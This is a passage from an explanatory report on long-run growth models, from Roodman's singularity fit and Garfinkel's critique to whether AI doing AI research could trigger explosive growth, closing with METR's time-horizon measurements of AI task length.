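He also points out that the argument can be extended beyond the next mode. Suppose that each mode lasts for eight doublings and that each doubles output 200 times as fast as the last. A mode with a two-week doubling time would last 16 weeks, the one after it about 13 hours, and the next about four minutes. These durations add up to a finite time, so a sequence of exponential modes can also end in a singularity if nothing limits how short the modes become.

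### Roodman's model with random shocks

Kremer's statistical method treated departures from the curve as separate errors. In a real economy, a shock affects everything that follows. An epidemic that delays an invention also delays the later inventions that depend on it. Roodman therefore built random shocks into the growth process itself:

growth rate of Y = sY^B + δ + random shock

Here Y is gross world product, the total output of the world economy, and s reflects how much of it people invest and how productive that investment is. The constant δ is usually negative and represents depreciation, the gradual loss of things like equipment and knowledge. Without δ and the shocks, dY/dt = sY^(1+B), so B = r − 1.

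Roodman calls this an outside view, a forecast based on the record of similar past cases. He contrasts it with an inside view, which is based on the particular causes now at work. The inside view suggests world growth of 2.5% a year or less, because population growth is slowing and poorer countries will gradually have less catching up to do with richer ones.

Roodman's preferred fit uses data from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and gives B = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Half of the simulated futures reach infinite output by 2047. If the model is correct, the probability that output never becomes infinite is about 10^−69.

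| Data | r | Median date of infinite output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE–2019, annual figures after 1950 | 1.52 | 2060 |
| 1 million BCE–2019, ten-yearly figures after 1950 | 1.63 | 2041 |
| 10,000 BCE–2019, ten-yearly figures after 1950 | 1.55 | 2047 |
| 10,000 BCE–2000, ten-yearly figures after 1950 | 1.60 | 2031 |
| 10,000 BCE–2000, with the economist Bradford De Long's output estimates | 1.52 | 2022 |

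Roodman prefers one figure per decade because short booms and recessions in annual data can hide the long-run relationship between output and growth. He leaves out the earliest data because spoken language may have changed the growth process.

The starting date strongly affects what Roodman's model implies about the past. When the model starts in 1 million BCE, it puts the chance that humanity never takes off at 97.8%, but when it starts in 10,000 BCE and is fitted only to data from then on, takeoff is almost certain. Roodman suggests that the first result might be an observer selection effect, since only a species that took off could study its own growth. He also recognises that the model may be wrong.

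The model works less well for other measures. For population alone, the median projected date of the singularity is 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. In simulations that start in 10,000 BCE, output per person typically becomes infinite by 6600 BCE. Roodman warned that the equation suits total output better than either measure, because it assumes that a quantity grows by reinvesting part of itself.

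Even for total output, the model's errors follow a pattern. Output rose faster than the model predicted in the nineteenth century and more slowly after 1960. When Roodman fitted the model only to data before 1820, it gave about a 10% chance that output in 1820 would be as high as it actually was. That is mild evidence of a break at the industrial revolution, but it doesn't rule out continuous acceleration with large shocks.

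### The slowdown since 1960

World population growth slowed mainly because total fertility fell from 4.97 births per woman in 1950–55 to 2.47 in 2015–20. Higher incomes no longer led to larger families, so the Malthusian link in Kremer's explanation no longer held. Growth in world output also stopped accelerating around the middle of the twentieth century.

In Roodman's model, the missing acceleration results from a run of unfavourable shocks. If we ignore depreciation and later shocks, a quantity with r = 1.55 that will become infinite in 28 years must already be growing at 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5% a year. Growth actually averaged about 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2019. If the model started from that rate, the singularity would move to about 2069.

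The model's median forecast put the singularity 31 years away, in 2031, when it used data up to 2000, and still 28 years away, in 2047, when it used data up to 2019. Adding 19 years of data delayed the forecast date by 16 years, which is a poor result for a model that predicts steadily faster growth.

The slowdown is also hard to reconcile with Hanson's account. If industry's underlying doubling time is 6.3 years, world growth should have kept rising as industry replaced farming. A simpler account of stages, in which growth moved to a higher steady rate during the industrial revolution, fits the recent record more easily. But it does so by taking the new rate from the data, without explaining why growth settled there.

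Economic theory can explain the lack of acceleration since 1880 without a run of bad luck. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, an essay by one of Roodman's colleagues, argues that the most plausible models have diminishing returns to the search for new ideas. In these models, steady growth requires an exponentially growing population, so the essay concludes that the lack of acceleration is unsurprising. But if more output again led to more people, the same models would predict superexponential growth.

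Roodman finds population growth a sensible candidate but notes that in the United States it fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about 1.7% a year. He argues that steady growth is generally hard to explain with models in which every input to the economy depends on output, because they tend to collapse or explode unless their parameters take special values. Economists usually get steady growth by assuming that some input, such as population or technology, grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model.

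The steady growth of the last two centuries is less reassuring than it looks, but acceleration may not resume. Roodman considers whether the steady period is a temporary departure from accelerating growth or the start of a lasting slowdown.

### Where do the early figures come from?

Nobody counted the world's population in 10,000 BCE, and estimates for earlier dates are even more speculative. Deevey estimated the population in 300,000 BCE by multiplying an inhabited area of 85 million square kilometres by an assumed density of 0.012 people per square kilometre, which gives about one million people.

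Hanson called such figures "forty year old speculations" and preferred the anthropologist Kenneth Weiss's estimate of half a million people between 1 million and 500,000 BCE. Roodman checked the calculation and found that multiplying Weiss's area by his density gave 9.65 million. He wrote to Weiss, who readily assumed the paper contained an error.

Later figures are also poorly supported. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) traced Kremer's estimates from 10,000 to 400 BCE to what appears to be a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30%, but researchers often copied or adjusted one another's figures. Kremer and Roodman both relied on McEvedy and Jones, so the similar shapes they found aren't independent evidence. HYDE, a database built for climate research, gives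 a 75% margin of error for the population in 1 CE and 100% for 10,000 BCE.

Some output estimates contain explicit assumptions about growth. De Long found that, between the early nineteenth century and about the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. He used this relationship to estimate incomes before 1820 from population growth, as far back as 1 million BCE. Faster population growth therefore automatically produces higher income in his series, and a model fitted to the series will partly recover this assumption.

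The rule did poorly where Roodman could check it against later work by Angus Maddison, the economic historian whose figures most long-run studies use.

| Year | Income per person, De Long's method | Income per person, Maddison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $404 | $467 |
| 1000 | $494 | $453 |
| 1500 | $512 | $566 |

Roodman relied on Maddison's figures instead, but had to fill the gaps by assuming a subsistence income of $400 in 10,000 BCE and letting income rise and fall with population between Maddison's dates. As a result, his estimate of income per person falls from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, although historians think average incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death.

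To test how much such errors matter, Roodman lowered all the historical figures in proportion to their uncertainty, then raised them in the same way. B ranged only from 0.49 to 0.62, and the median singularity date from 2043 to 2050. But this test moves all the early figures in the same direction, so it doesn't cover the possibility that one important figure is wrong while its neighbours are right.

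Whether population growth accelerated after 1 CE depends on the estimate of the population in that year. If it was 170 million, as McEvedy and Jones estimated, the population grew about 60% faster over the next 1,500 years than over the previous 10,000. If it was about 230 million, as estimated by Maddison, who preferred higher figures for Asia, the population grew at the same rate in both periods.

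### Does the record show acceleration before industry?

Both accounts accept that growth sped up around the industrial revolution, so Garfinkel looked for evidence of acceleration before it. He fitted the equation

growth rate of P = aP^b

to population data from 10,000 BCE onwards, where b plays the same role as Roodman's B. For data up to 1700, the confidence interval for b ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. That includes exponential growth (b = 0) and mild acceleration, but excludes a growth rate proportional to population (b = 1). As he added later dates, b did not become significantly greater than 0 until about 1750.

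When Garfinkel gave more weight to longer intervals, he did find significant acceleration for most of the period. But this result depended mainly on the interval from 10,000 to 5,000 BCE, when farming began. Without that interval, he again found no significant acceleration before roughly the industrial revolution.

A positive b in the full record can't distinguish continuous acceleration from growth in stages, because a single jump in the growth rate also produces a positive b. Garfinkel gives the example of a population with no growth before 1700 and steady 2% growth afterwards. The equation would show significant acceleration over the whole period, although the growth rate was constant before and after 1700.

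Garfinkel also examined archaeological population estimates based on the number of bones, pieces of charcoal and other remains that researchers have dated to each period. In most regions, these show a concentrated burst of population growth, followed in many cases by a level or falling population. Researchers often attribute the burst to the start of intensive farming. This pattern favours separate accelerations, but Garfinkel thought there was about a one in three chance that the data are almost useless for this purpose.

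In the comments on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for 1 to 1500 CE were too uncertain to show acceleration. He was less persuaded by the archaeological bursts, because they happened at different times in different regions and a model of continuous growth with random shocks can produce similar ones. He also suspected that population counts from dated remains become unreliable when people change how they live and what they leave behind.

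Christiano suggested comparing growth over much longer periods. If the population grew fivefold between 1 and 1700 CE and had grown at the same rate for the previous 10,000 years, it would have increased 13,000-fold by 1 CE. Given a population of 170 million in 1 CE, this implies only about 13,000 people in 10,000 BCE, which is far too few. But if the population only doubled between 1 and 1500, the same method gives a hundredfold increase and an initial population of 1.7 million, which is much more plausible. The comparison is more powerful than one between neighbouring centuries, but it still depends heavily on the figure for 1 CE.

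Growth after 1500 is better documented. Christiano thought it counted against separate exponential stages because the growth rate kept rising for several centuries. Garfinkel replied that a transition could spread gradually from country to country. The arrival of maize and potatoes from the Americas, which may have been a one-off event, also raised population growth in Europe and Asia. Even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by as much as 15%, so Garfinkel warned against reading much into the exact shape of earlier curves.

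The industrial revolution began in a small part of the world. Garfinkel argued that if a larger population were the main cause of faster innovation, China would have been a more likely starting place than Britain, since it had about 30 times as many people. Christiano thought that growth was accelerating worldwide and that the location was a matter of chance. He thought China might have industrialised within a few more centuries.

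The economic historian Anton Howes explained in the same discussion why world totals might miss an important change. Each new technology raises productivity by a limited amount, and its effect on total output depends on the size of the industry that uses it. A great improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would barely have affected an economy that consisted mostly of farming. A change may therefore appear in the records of individual industries or countries long before it appears in the world total.

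In *When Did Growth Begin?*, first published in 2021, the economists Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson separated changes in England's productivity from the large swings in wages that plagues caused. They found no productivity growth before 1600, slow growth from then on, and faster growth from about 1810. A long period without growth followed by a break favours stages over steady acceleration. But the two increases in the growth rate came two centuries apart and could also belong to a gradual transition, and the estimates cover productivity in England rather than world output.

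### Any B above zero leads to a singularity

Garfinkel's post defined the continuous account as the claim that the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy, which is B = 1 in Roodman's notation. Roodman replied in the comments that the test should be whether B is above 0, because any positive B makes growth accelerate to a singularity. His estimate of B since 10,000 BCE is 0.55, which is well below 1 but still implies infinite output within decades.

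If B is positive, its size affects when the singularity occurs, not whether it does. Without shocks or depreciation, the time until the singularity is 1/(B × the current growth rate). At 3% growth, it is 33 years if B is 1, 61 years if B is 0.55 and 333 years if B is 0.1. A confidence interval for B from −0.2 to 0.5 therefore includes both permanent exponential growth (B = 0) and a singularity within 70 years.

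Garfinkel agreed that whether B > 0 was a more important question than whether B = 1. He had focused on B = 1 partly because the archaeological graphs were too rough to distinguish a small positive B from zero. He said that, given accurate data from 5000 BCE to 1700, he would not count the continuous account as consistent with the record if the estimate of b were significantly below 0.5.

Roodman's figure of 0.55 can't meet this standard by itself, because it comes from a record that includes the industrial revolution. Roodman accepted that growth might have accelerated in separate episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that all these episodes are in the past. He still wanted an equation that would explain why they occur.

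Christiano defended continuous acceleration as simpler, because three exponentials need more parameters than a single power law. Garfinkel gave more weight to the differences between foraging, farming and industrial societies, and doubted that one equation with fixed parameters could describe all three. We can't determine from population figures alone how much weight to give simplicity.

### What the fits agree on

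In all of these accounts, the growth rate has risen greatly since the time of the first farmers, so a forecaster can reject the claim that the rate has always been constant. The record also shows that a growth rate can hold for many generations and then change, so two centuries of fairly steady growth in the richest countries don't guarantee a third.

The accounts lead to very different futures:

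| Account | Future of world output |
|---|---|
| The industrial revolution was the last jump | Steady growth. At 2.5% a year, output doubles in 28 years |
| Industrial growth is an S-curve | Growth fades as people run out of major inventions |
| Hanson's next growth mode | Output doubles every 9 to 16 days once the mode dominates |
| Roodman's preferred fit | Infinite output by 2047 in half of the simulations |

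According to the essay by Roodman's colleague, the model also gives a 50% chance that annual growth will reach 30% by 2043. Such growth would transform the world economy even if the equation stopped applying soon afterwards.

Acceleration can also end in collapse. Roodman changed a simulation of his theoretical model so that economic activity used up natural resources, which renewed slowly. Growth accelerated as before until resources ran out, and output then fell to zero. He didn't offer this as a forecast, and people might respond to shortages in ways the simulation left out. But the simulation shows that a record of accelerating growth is compatible with a crash as well as an explosion.

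Someone who believes the economy grew in stages can still expect further acceleration. Garfinkel reasoned that if the growth rate has jumped twice in human history, the chance of at least one more jump is probably above 50%, though the figure depends on the forecaster's starting assumptions. A third jump could still be thousands of years away. Hanson expected it within a century, but that depends on the further assumption that the economy doubles a similar number of times in each stage.

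Roodman concluded that because his model allows infinite output, giving it even a tiny probability of being right makes the average forecast of future output infinite. That average comes entirely from the part of the model that he considers physically impossible, so it isn't useful for predicting how large the economy will become.

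## Which explanation of industrial growth applies when machines do the research?

Growth curves alone can't show whether the world economy will accelerate again, but the causes of earlier growth might. Economists have several explanations of the industrial revolution, and each has different implications for AI because developers can copy a trained system that does research. Each copy needs only a computer to run on, while a human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and educate.

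### Explanations of industrialisation

In Kremer's population explanation, more people have more ideas, and better technology supports more people. This loop broke when families stopped having more children as they got richer. Machine researchers could restore it, since better technology would pay for more chips and allow each chip to run more AI systems. Growth could then accelerate as it did before the twentieth century, but much faster, because adding researchers would no longer require waiting for children to grow up.

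The economist Oded Galor gives education a larger role. In the theory he developed with David Weil, faster technological change made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each one. Economic growth then raised incomes instead of supporting a larger population. Parents have to choose between having more children and educating each one better because every child must be educated from the beginning. An AI developer pays for training once and can then run as many copies as its computers can hold. A weaker trade-off would remain, because a more capable model usually needs more computing power per copy.

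Other economic historians emphasise energy and machinery. Robert Allen argued that Britain industrialised first because its wages were high and its coal was cheap, so inventors could profit from machines that used coal to save labour. If he is right, copies of AI researchers could produce plenty of new designs, but the economy would grow only as fast as companies could build power stations, factories and chips.

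If machines also do the building, output can keep doubling without new ideas. For example, if automated factories can make a complete copy of themselves, including their power supply, every two years, output doubles every two years. In the review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate by itself, while automating research might not.

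Douglass North and others credit industrial growth to institutions, such as secure property rights and limits on rulers' power, that made it safer to invest and invent. Institutions could also hold AI back. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Several of these causes may have worked together. Britain had a growing population, cheap coal and fairly secure property rights at the same time, so it is hard to separate their effects using British history.

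### What steady growth reveals about research

Many recent models of AI research start from a version of the population explanation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Its central equation is an idea production function, which relates research effort and existing knowledge to the rate of new discoveries:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ measures how productive they are. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 74%. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of A reduces its growth rate by 24% unless more researchers join.

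Suppose the number of researchers grows at a steady rate n. The extra researchers push up the growth rate of technology by λn a year, while rising difficulty pulls it down by βg a year, where g is the growth rate itself. Growth is steady when the two effects cancel, which gives

g = λn/β

If the number of researchers grows by 10% a year and technology improves by 20% a year, λ must be twice β. We can infer only this ratio from a record of steady growth, so λ could be 0.8 and β 0.4, or λ could be 0.4 and β 0.2.

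*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows what happens to this equation when AI systems do the research. Let A now measure how efficiently AI systems use computing power, and let C be the computing power available for research. Doubling either one doubles the number of AI researchers, so L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this is the power law from the start of the report, with a growth exponent of 1 + λ − β. The two pairs now lead to different futures, even if the AI researchers at first do the same amount of work as the people they replace.

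| | λ = 0.8, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Past growth, with researchers increasing 10% a year | 20% a year | 20% a year |
| Growth exponent with AI researchers | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Time from the switch to the singularity | 12.5 years | 25 years |
| The same, if the switch also multiplies research labour by ten | 2 years | 10 years |

The gap widens in the last row because tenfold labour makes progress 6.3 times as fast when λ is 0.8, but only 2.5 times as fast when it is 0.4.

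A period in which research effort stopped growing would let us tell the two pairs apart. After ten years with no new researchers, technology would be improving by 11% a year under the first pair and 14% under the second.

Better institutions would raise δ in this model. With human researchers, doubling δ speeds up growth only temporarily, because researchers reach the harder ideas sooner, and growth then returns to λn/β. With AI researchers and an exponent above 1, doubling δ would halve the time to the singularity.

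### When the ratio settles the matter

Both pairs lead to a singularity because λ is larger than β. The exponent 1 + λ − β is above 1 whenever the ratio λ/β is above 1, and steady growth does identify that ratio. Past growth could therefore show whether the modelled growth explodes, even though it can't show when. But this requires several assumptions:

- AI systems can do every research task that people do.
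- More research labour helps even without more computing power for experiments.
- λ and β stay the same when machines replace people, and as technology improves.
- The historical figures for research effort include computers as well as staff.
- Doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers.

The last assumption fixes the scale on which technology is measured. Measuring technology by A² instead would double its past growth rate, and so the apparent ratio, without any real change. Comparing the ratio with 1 makes sense only on the scale where technology and AI labour rise in proportion.

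Even under these assumptions, growth can't become infinite if every round of AI development takes some minimum time.

In the equation, AI researchers become more numerous but not smarter, so the essay calls the result an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion. It suggests treating the model as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

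### Thorstad's objection from diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that forecasts of an intelligence explosion rest on growth assumptions that nobody has adequately supported. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI systems may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it far exceeded ours.

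His main evidence is that research gets harder as researchers use up the easier ideas. In the 1950s, each billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending produced more than forty drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

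He also cites a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Companies kept Moore's Law going only by vastly increasing their research effort.

Falling research productivity shows that β is above zero, but an explosion in Jones's model requires only that β is smaller than λ. At one doubling every two years, computing power doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. To keep up this pace, research effort had to rise eighteenfold, or just over four doublings. The ratio λ/β is therefore about 5, well above the threshold of 1.

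Each doubling of computing power took only about 14% more work than the last. In the simple version of Solomonoff's model, computing power would become infinite in less than five years if AI researchers running on the newest chips had taken over with a fixed budget and the first doubling had taken two years. Bloom's data support Yudkowsky's claim that computing power grew faster than the investment behind it, though part of that investment paid for factories and equipment rather than thought.

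Diminishing returns were probably much steeper in agriculture than in semiconductors. If crop yields were growing at about 2% a year, an illustrative figure, each doubling of yields would have taken roughly three times as much research as the one before. Research productivity fell further in semiconductors only because they improved so much more than crop yields did.

Thorstad also argues that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Many quantities accelerate for a while and then level off, so an advocate of explosive growth has to show that rapid growth would continue while intelligence increased by many orders of magnitude. Even exponential growth can be slow. A quantity growing at 2% a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, whereas in one of Bostrom's models intelligence grows that much in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

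The ratio for semiconductors weakens the argument from diminishing returns but doesn't meet this second demand. It comes from a period when people did the research, and λ or β could change when AI systems take it over. The ratio also measures the quantity of computing, while Thorstad disputes a claim about general intelligence. An enormous number of AI researchers could still make slow progress towards a more intelligent one.

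Falling research productivity may have another cause. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* cites Philippe Aghion and colleagues, who argue that Bloom's findings are compatible with a model in which the number of product lines rises with the population. In that model, each product becomes harder to improve, but entrepreneurs replace it with a new one that is still easy to improve.

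In this kind of model, growth can depend on the number of researchers per product. If AI researchers multiply while the number of products stays fixed, each product gets more research and growth accelerates. If companies add products as quickly as they add AI researchers, research per product stays the same and growth doesn't accelerate. We can't infer from the past which would happen, because the number of researchers has never risen that far ahead of the number of people.

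### Estimates for AI software

For AI software, the ratio compares how quickly algorithms have become more efficient with how quickly research effort has grown. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computation needed to match the language model GPT-2 on a standard measure of training fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

Other estimates of efficiency growth vary widely. Some cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large collection of text, while others cover the whole development process. Staff at the leading companies grew about two to three times a year, and the total supply of AI chips grew about 3.3 times. If total research effort tripled each year, the estimates imply these ratios:

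| Annual gain in efficiency | What it covers | Implied λ/β |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining, small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining, largest models | 0.8 |
| 3 times | Pretraining, 2024 estimate | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | Whole process, 2025 estimate | 1.1 |
| 10 times | Whole process, 2026 estimate | 2.1 |

The range extends well below and well above 1, so we can't tell from these data whether fully automated software research would lead to explosive growth. Companies also don't publish enough about their spending to show whether research effort really tripled.

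Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho compared several kinds of software and other technologies in their 2024 survey *Estimating Idea Production* and found it possible that the ratio is above 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the survey's evidence as imperfect and mixed.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, the survey and a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson both found that better software doesn't make further improvements easy enough for a fixed number of human researchers to sustain acceleration. An explosion would therefore need the extra feedback from AI systems doing research.

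### Can more thinking replace experiments?

AI researchers need computing power to run experiments as well as to think. If they can make up for running fewer experiments by choosing them more carefully, a larger AI workforce could keep accelerating progress on a fixed supply of chips. If they can't, most of the extra researchers will be waiting for results.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs a company uses when their relative price changes by 1%. Inputs with σ above 1 are substitutes, and inputs with σ below 1 are complements. The next table shows how much total research effort rises when labour increases and computing power stays fixed, assuming the two inputs are equally important at the start.

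| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.048 times | 1.049 times | 1.049 times |
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 times | 32 times | 266 times |

A 10% increase in labour has almost the same effect in all three cases, so we can learn little about σ from small changes in the past. AI could make a thousandfold increase possible, which would double research effort in the first case but multiply it by 266 in the last.

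Whitfill and Wu worked out what each case implies for an explosion driven by software alone, once AI systems can fully replace human researchers. If σ is above 1, λ has to be larger than β, as before. If σ is exactly 1, λ multiplied by labour's share of the research process has to be larger than β, because fixed computing power holds back the rest of the process. With a labour share of 40%, both earlier pairs fail this condition, and their exponents fall to 0.92 and 0.96.

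If σ is below 1, an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

One estimate of σ uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If companies responded by spending a larger share of their budgets on computing, then computing and researchers are probably substitutes.

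The first model, which measures computing power directly, gave σ = 2.58 (standard error 0.34). The second, which measures how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest AI models, gave σ = −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same companies' choices therefore imply that computing and labour are highly substitutable in the first model and barely substitutable in the second.

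For example, suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company responds by using 20 times as much of it per researcher. The first model gives σ = log 20/log 10, or about 1.3. Suppose also that the company's largest AI model now takes 100 times as much computing to train. A full-scale experiment is then ten times more expensive relative to wages, and the company can run only a fifth as many per researcher. The second model gives σ = log 5/log 10, or about 0.7.

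Which model applies depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest AI systems. If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, the first model fits better. Whitfill and Wu don't think it is obvious which is right.

Their data on research computing are also weak. OpenAI reportedly spent a third as much on computing for research as on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to all four companies in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

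The exact ratio wouldn't matter if it had stayed constant. But a constant ratio also implies that each company could always run the same number of full-scale experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. Other weaknesses they list include the small number of companies and the use of job advertisements for some wage data.

An experiment could provide better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, then compare their progress. Varying the amount of AI labour would be cheaper, and surveying managers would be cheaper still. The survey could ask how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

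### Other bottlenecks and feedback loops

The benefit of better algorithms may also depend on larger training runs. Let A be the quality of the algorithms and T the computing power used to train a model. Analysts often assume that the model's capability is A × T, so doubling either has the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme alternative, in which capability is min(A, T) × T. In that case, better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T.

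If A and T start equal and both rise tenfold, capability rises a hundredfold under either formula. If A then rises another tenfold while T stays fixed, capability rises tenfold under the first formula and doesn't change under the second. Data from the years in which algorithms and computing improved together therefore can't distinguish the two formulas.

A study of AI training by Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that past improvements in algorithms helped large models more than small ones, which supports part of the alternative. But companies may have looked for such improvements because they expected to train larger models. With a fixed supply of computing power, researchers might find algorithms that work better at a small scale. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think rapid self-improvement could still be possible.

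People may also remain a bottleneck. Suppose they have to do 10% of the work on each research project, and their part can't overlap with the rest. Even infinitely fast AI systems would then make research only ten times as fast. If AI systems could take over enough of people's tasks to cut the human share to 1%, the limit would rise to a hundred times.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this distinction into a growth model. When technology improves by 1%, AI systems do η% more research with the same computing power, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. If μ is zero, making AI systems more efficient can't remove a human bottleneck, however large η is. The model doesn't include experiments that use computing power, so even a large μ wouldn't rule out a bottleneck from the computing power those experiments need.

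Other feedback loops could compensate for weak returns in software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which discoveries in one sector help researchers in others, and higher output pays for more research. In this model, growth can explode even if no sector could accelerate by itself.

For example, suppose a 1% improvement in either software or hardware speeds up research in its own sector by 0.8% and in the other sector by 0.3%. Each sector's growth would slow down if the other stood still. But when both improve by 1%, research in each speeds up by 1.1%, which is enough for growth to accelerate.

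In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automated software research and automated 5% of the work in other sectors. The model reached a singularity within six years. They found that bottlenecks don't prevent a singularity if AI systems take over the remaining tasks quickly enough. The result depends heavily on that condition, and past growth provides little evidence about how quickly AI will learn the tasks that people find hardest to automate.

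### Is the present feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop while people still do much of the research. They multiply three quantities:

- The return to research, which is the ratio λ/β if research effort includes both labour and computing power.
- The percentage increase in research effort when AI capability rises by 1%.
- The percentage increase in AI capability when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%.

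If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself. They set the first quantity to 1 because efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year. For the third, they used the relationship between training compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which implies that tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index.

Once efficiency has tripled, research effort must also triple to keep the growth rate from falling. Seven more points would triple research effort if each point raised it by about 15%, and the threshold comes from this calculation.

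The 9% estimate comes from comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, no conclusive evidence showed that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain, which is about 9% per point, compounded over 16 points. At this rate, tripling efficiency raises research effort only about 1.9-fold.

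The finding that the loop is too weak depends on the return to research. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, as the highest estimate suggests, while research effort tripled, the return would be 2.1. Research effort would then need to rise only about 1.7-fold after each tripling of efficiency, and the existing 9% would be enough. That combination may be unrealistic, because research effort has probably also grown faster in recent years.

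Other errors could work in the opposite direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gain. Even if the estimate were accurate, the gain for research as a whole would be smaller, because labour is only one input to research.

They also describe how to use spending to estimate the effect of capability. A company can get more AI research by running more copies or by using a better model. Based on a 2023 study, one extra point on the index is worth roughly 15% to 30% more computing power for running AI researchers. To find the effect on total research effort, they multiply this figure by the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems.

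Even with the 30% figure, a company would have to spend half its research budget on running AI systems to reach the 15% threshold. There are no public data on how much companies spend on this, but the amount is rising quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

Cheaper copies of an AI system help only if they keep finding new ideas. In an experiment that Cunningham and colleagues discuss, the AI evaluation organisation METR asked AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements for longer, at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' results came from a single run, so they are weak evidence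 about AI research in general. But they suggest that adding copies of an AI system may help much less than adding human researchers with different ideas.

Cunningham and Parker Whitfill called the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026). They considered several reasons why an acceleration might fade, including shortages of data and computing power, but didn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They concluded they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

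Such an acceleration might stay within AI research. Algorithms are relatively easy to test, and computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems. AI systems could therefore improve rapidly at AI research but more slowly at jobs where success is harder to measure. Industrial growth would still depend on how quickly people could build, adopt and pay for the technology.

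## Do recent measurements of AI progress pick out one curve?

Researchers can test each new AI model as it comes out, but they can no longer measure the ability of *Homo erectus* or the output of the first farmers. The best-known measurements of AI progress come from METR, the organisation behind the NanoGPT experiment. They show rapid growth in the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete, and this growth seems to have sped up since about 2024.

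### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks that take a skilled person from one second to 30 hours. Professionals attempted most of the tasks, and METR defined the length of each of those as the geometric mean of the professionals' successful times. Each AI model tried every task about eight times.

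For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted the curve

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half. The slope β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For example, a model with a horizon of 2 hours and a slope of 0.86 would succeed on 80% of 24-minute tasks, 50% of 2-hour tasks and 20% of 10-hour tasks.

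The horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long an AI system works on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a 2-hour horizon doesn't mean even odds on every 2-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

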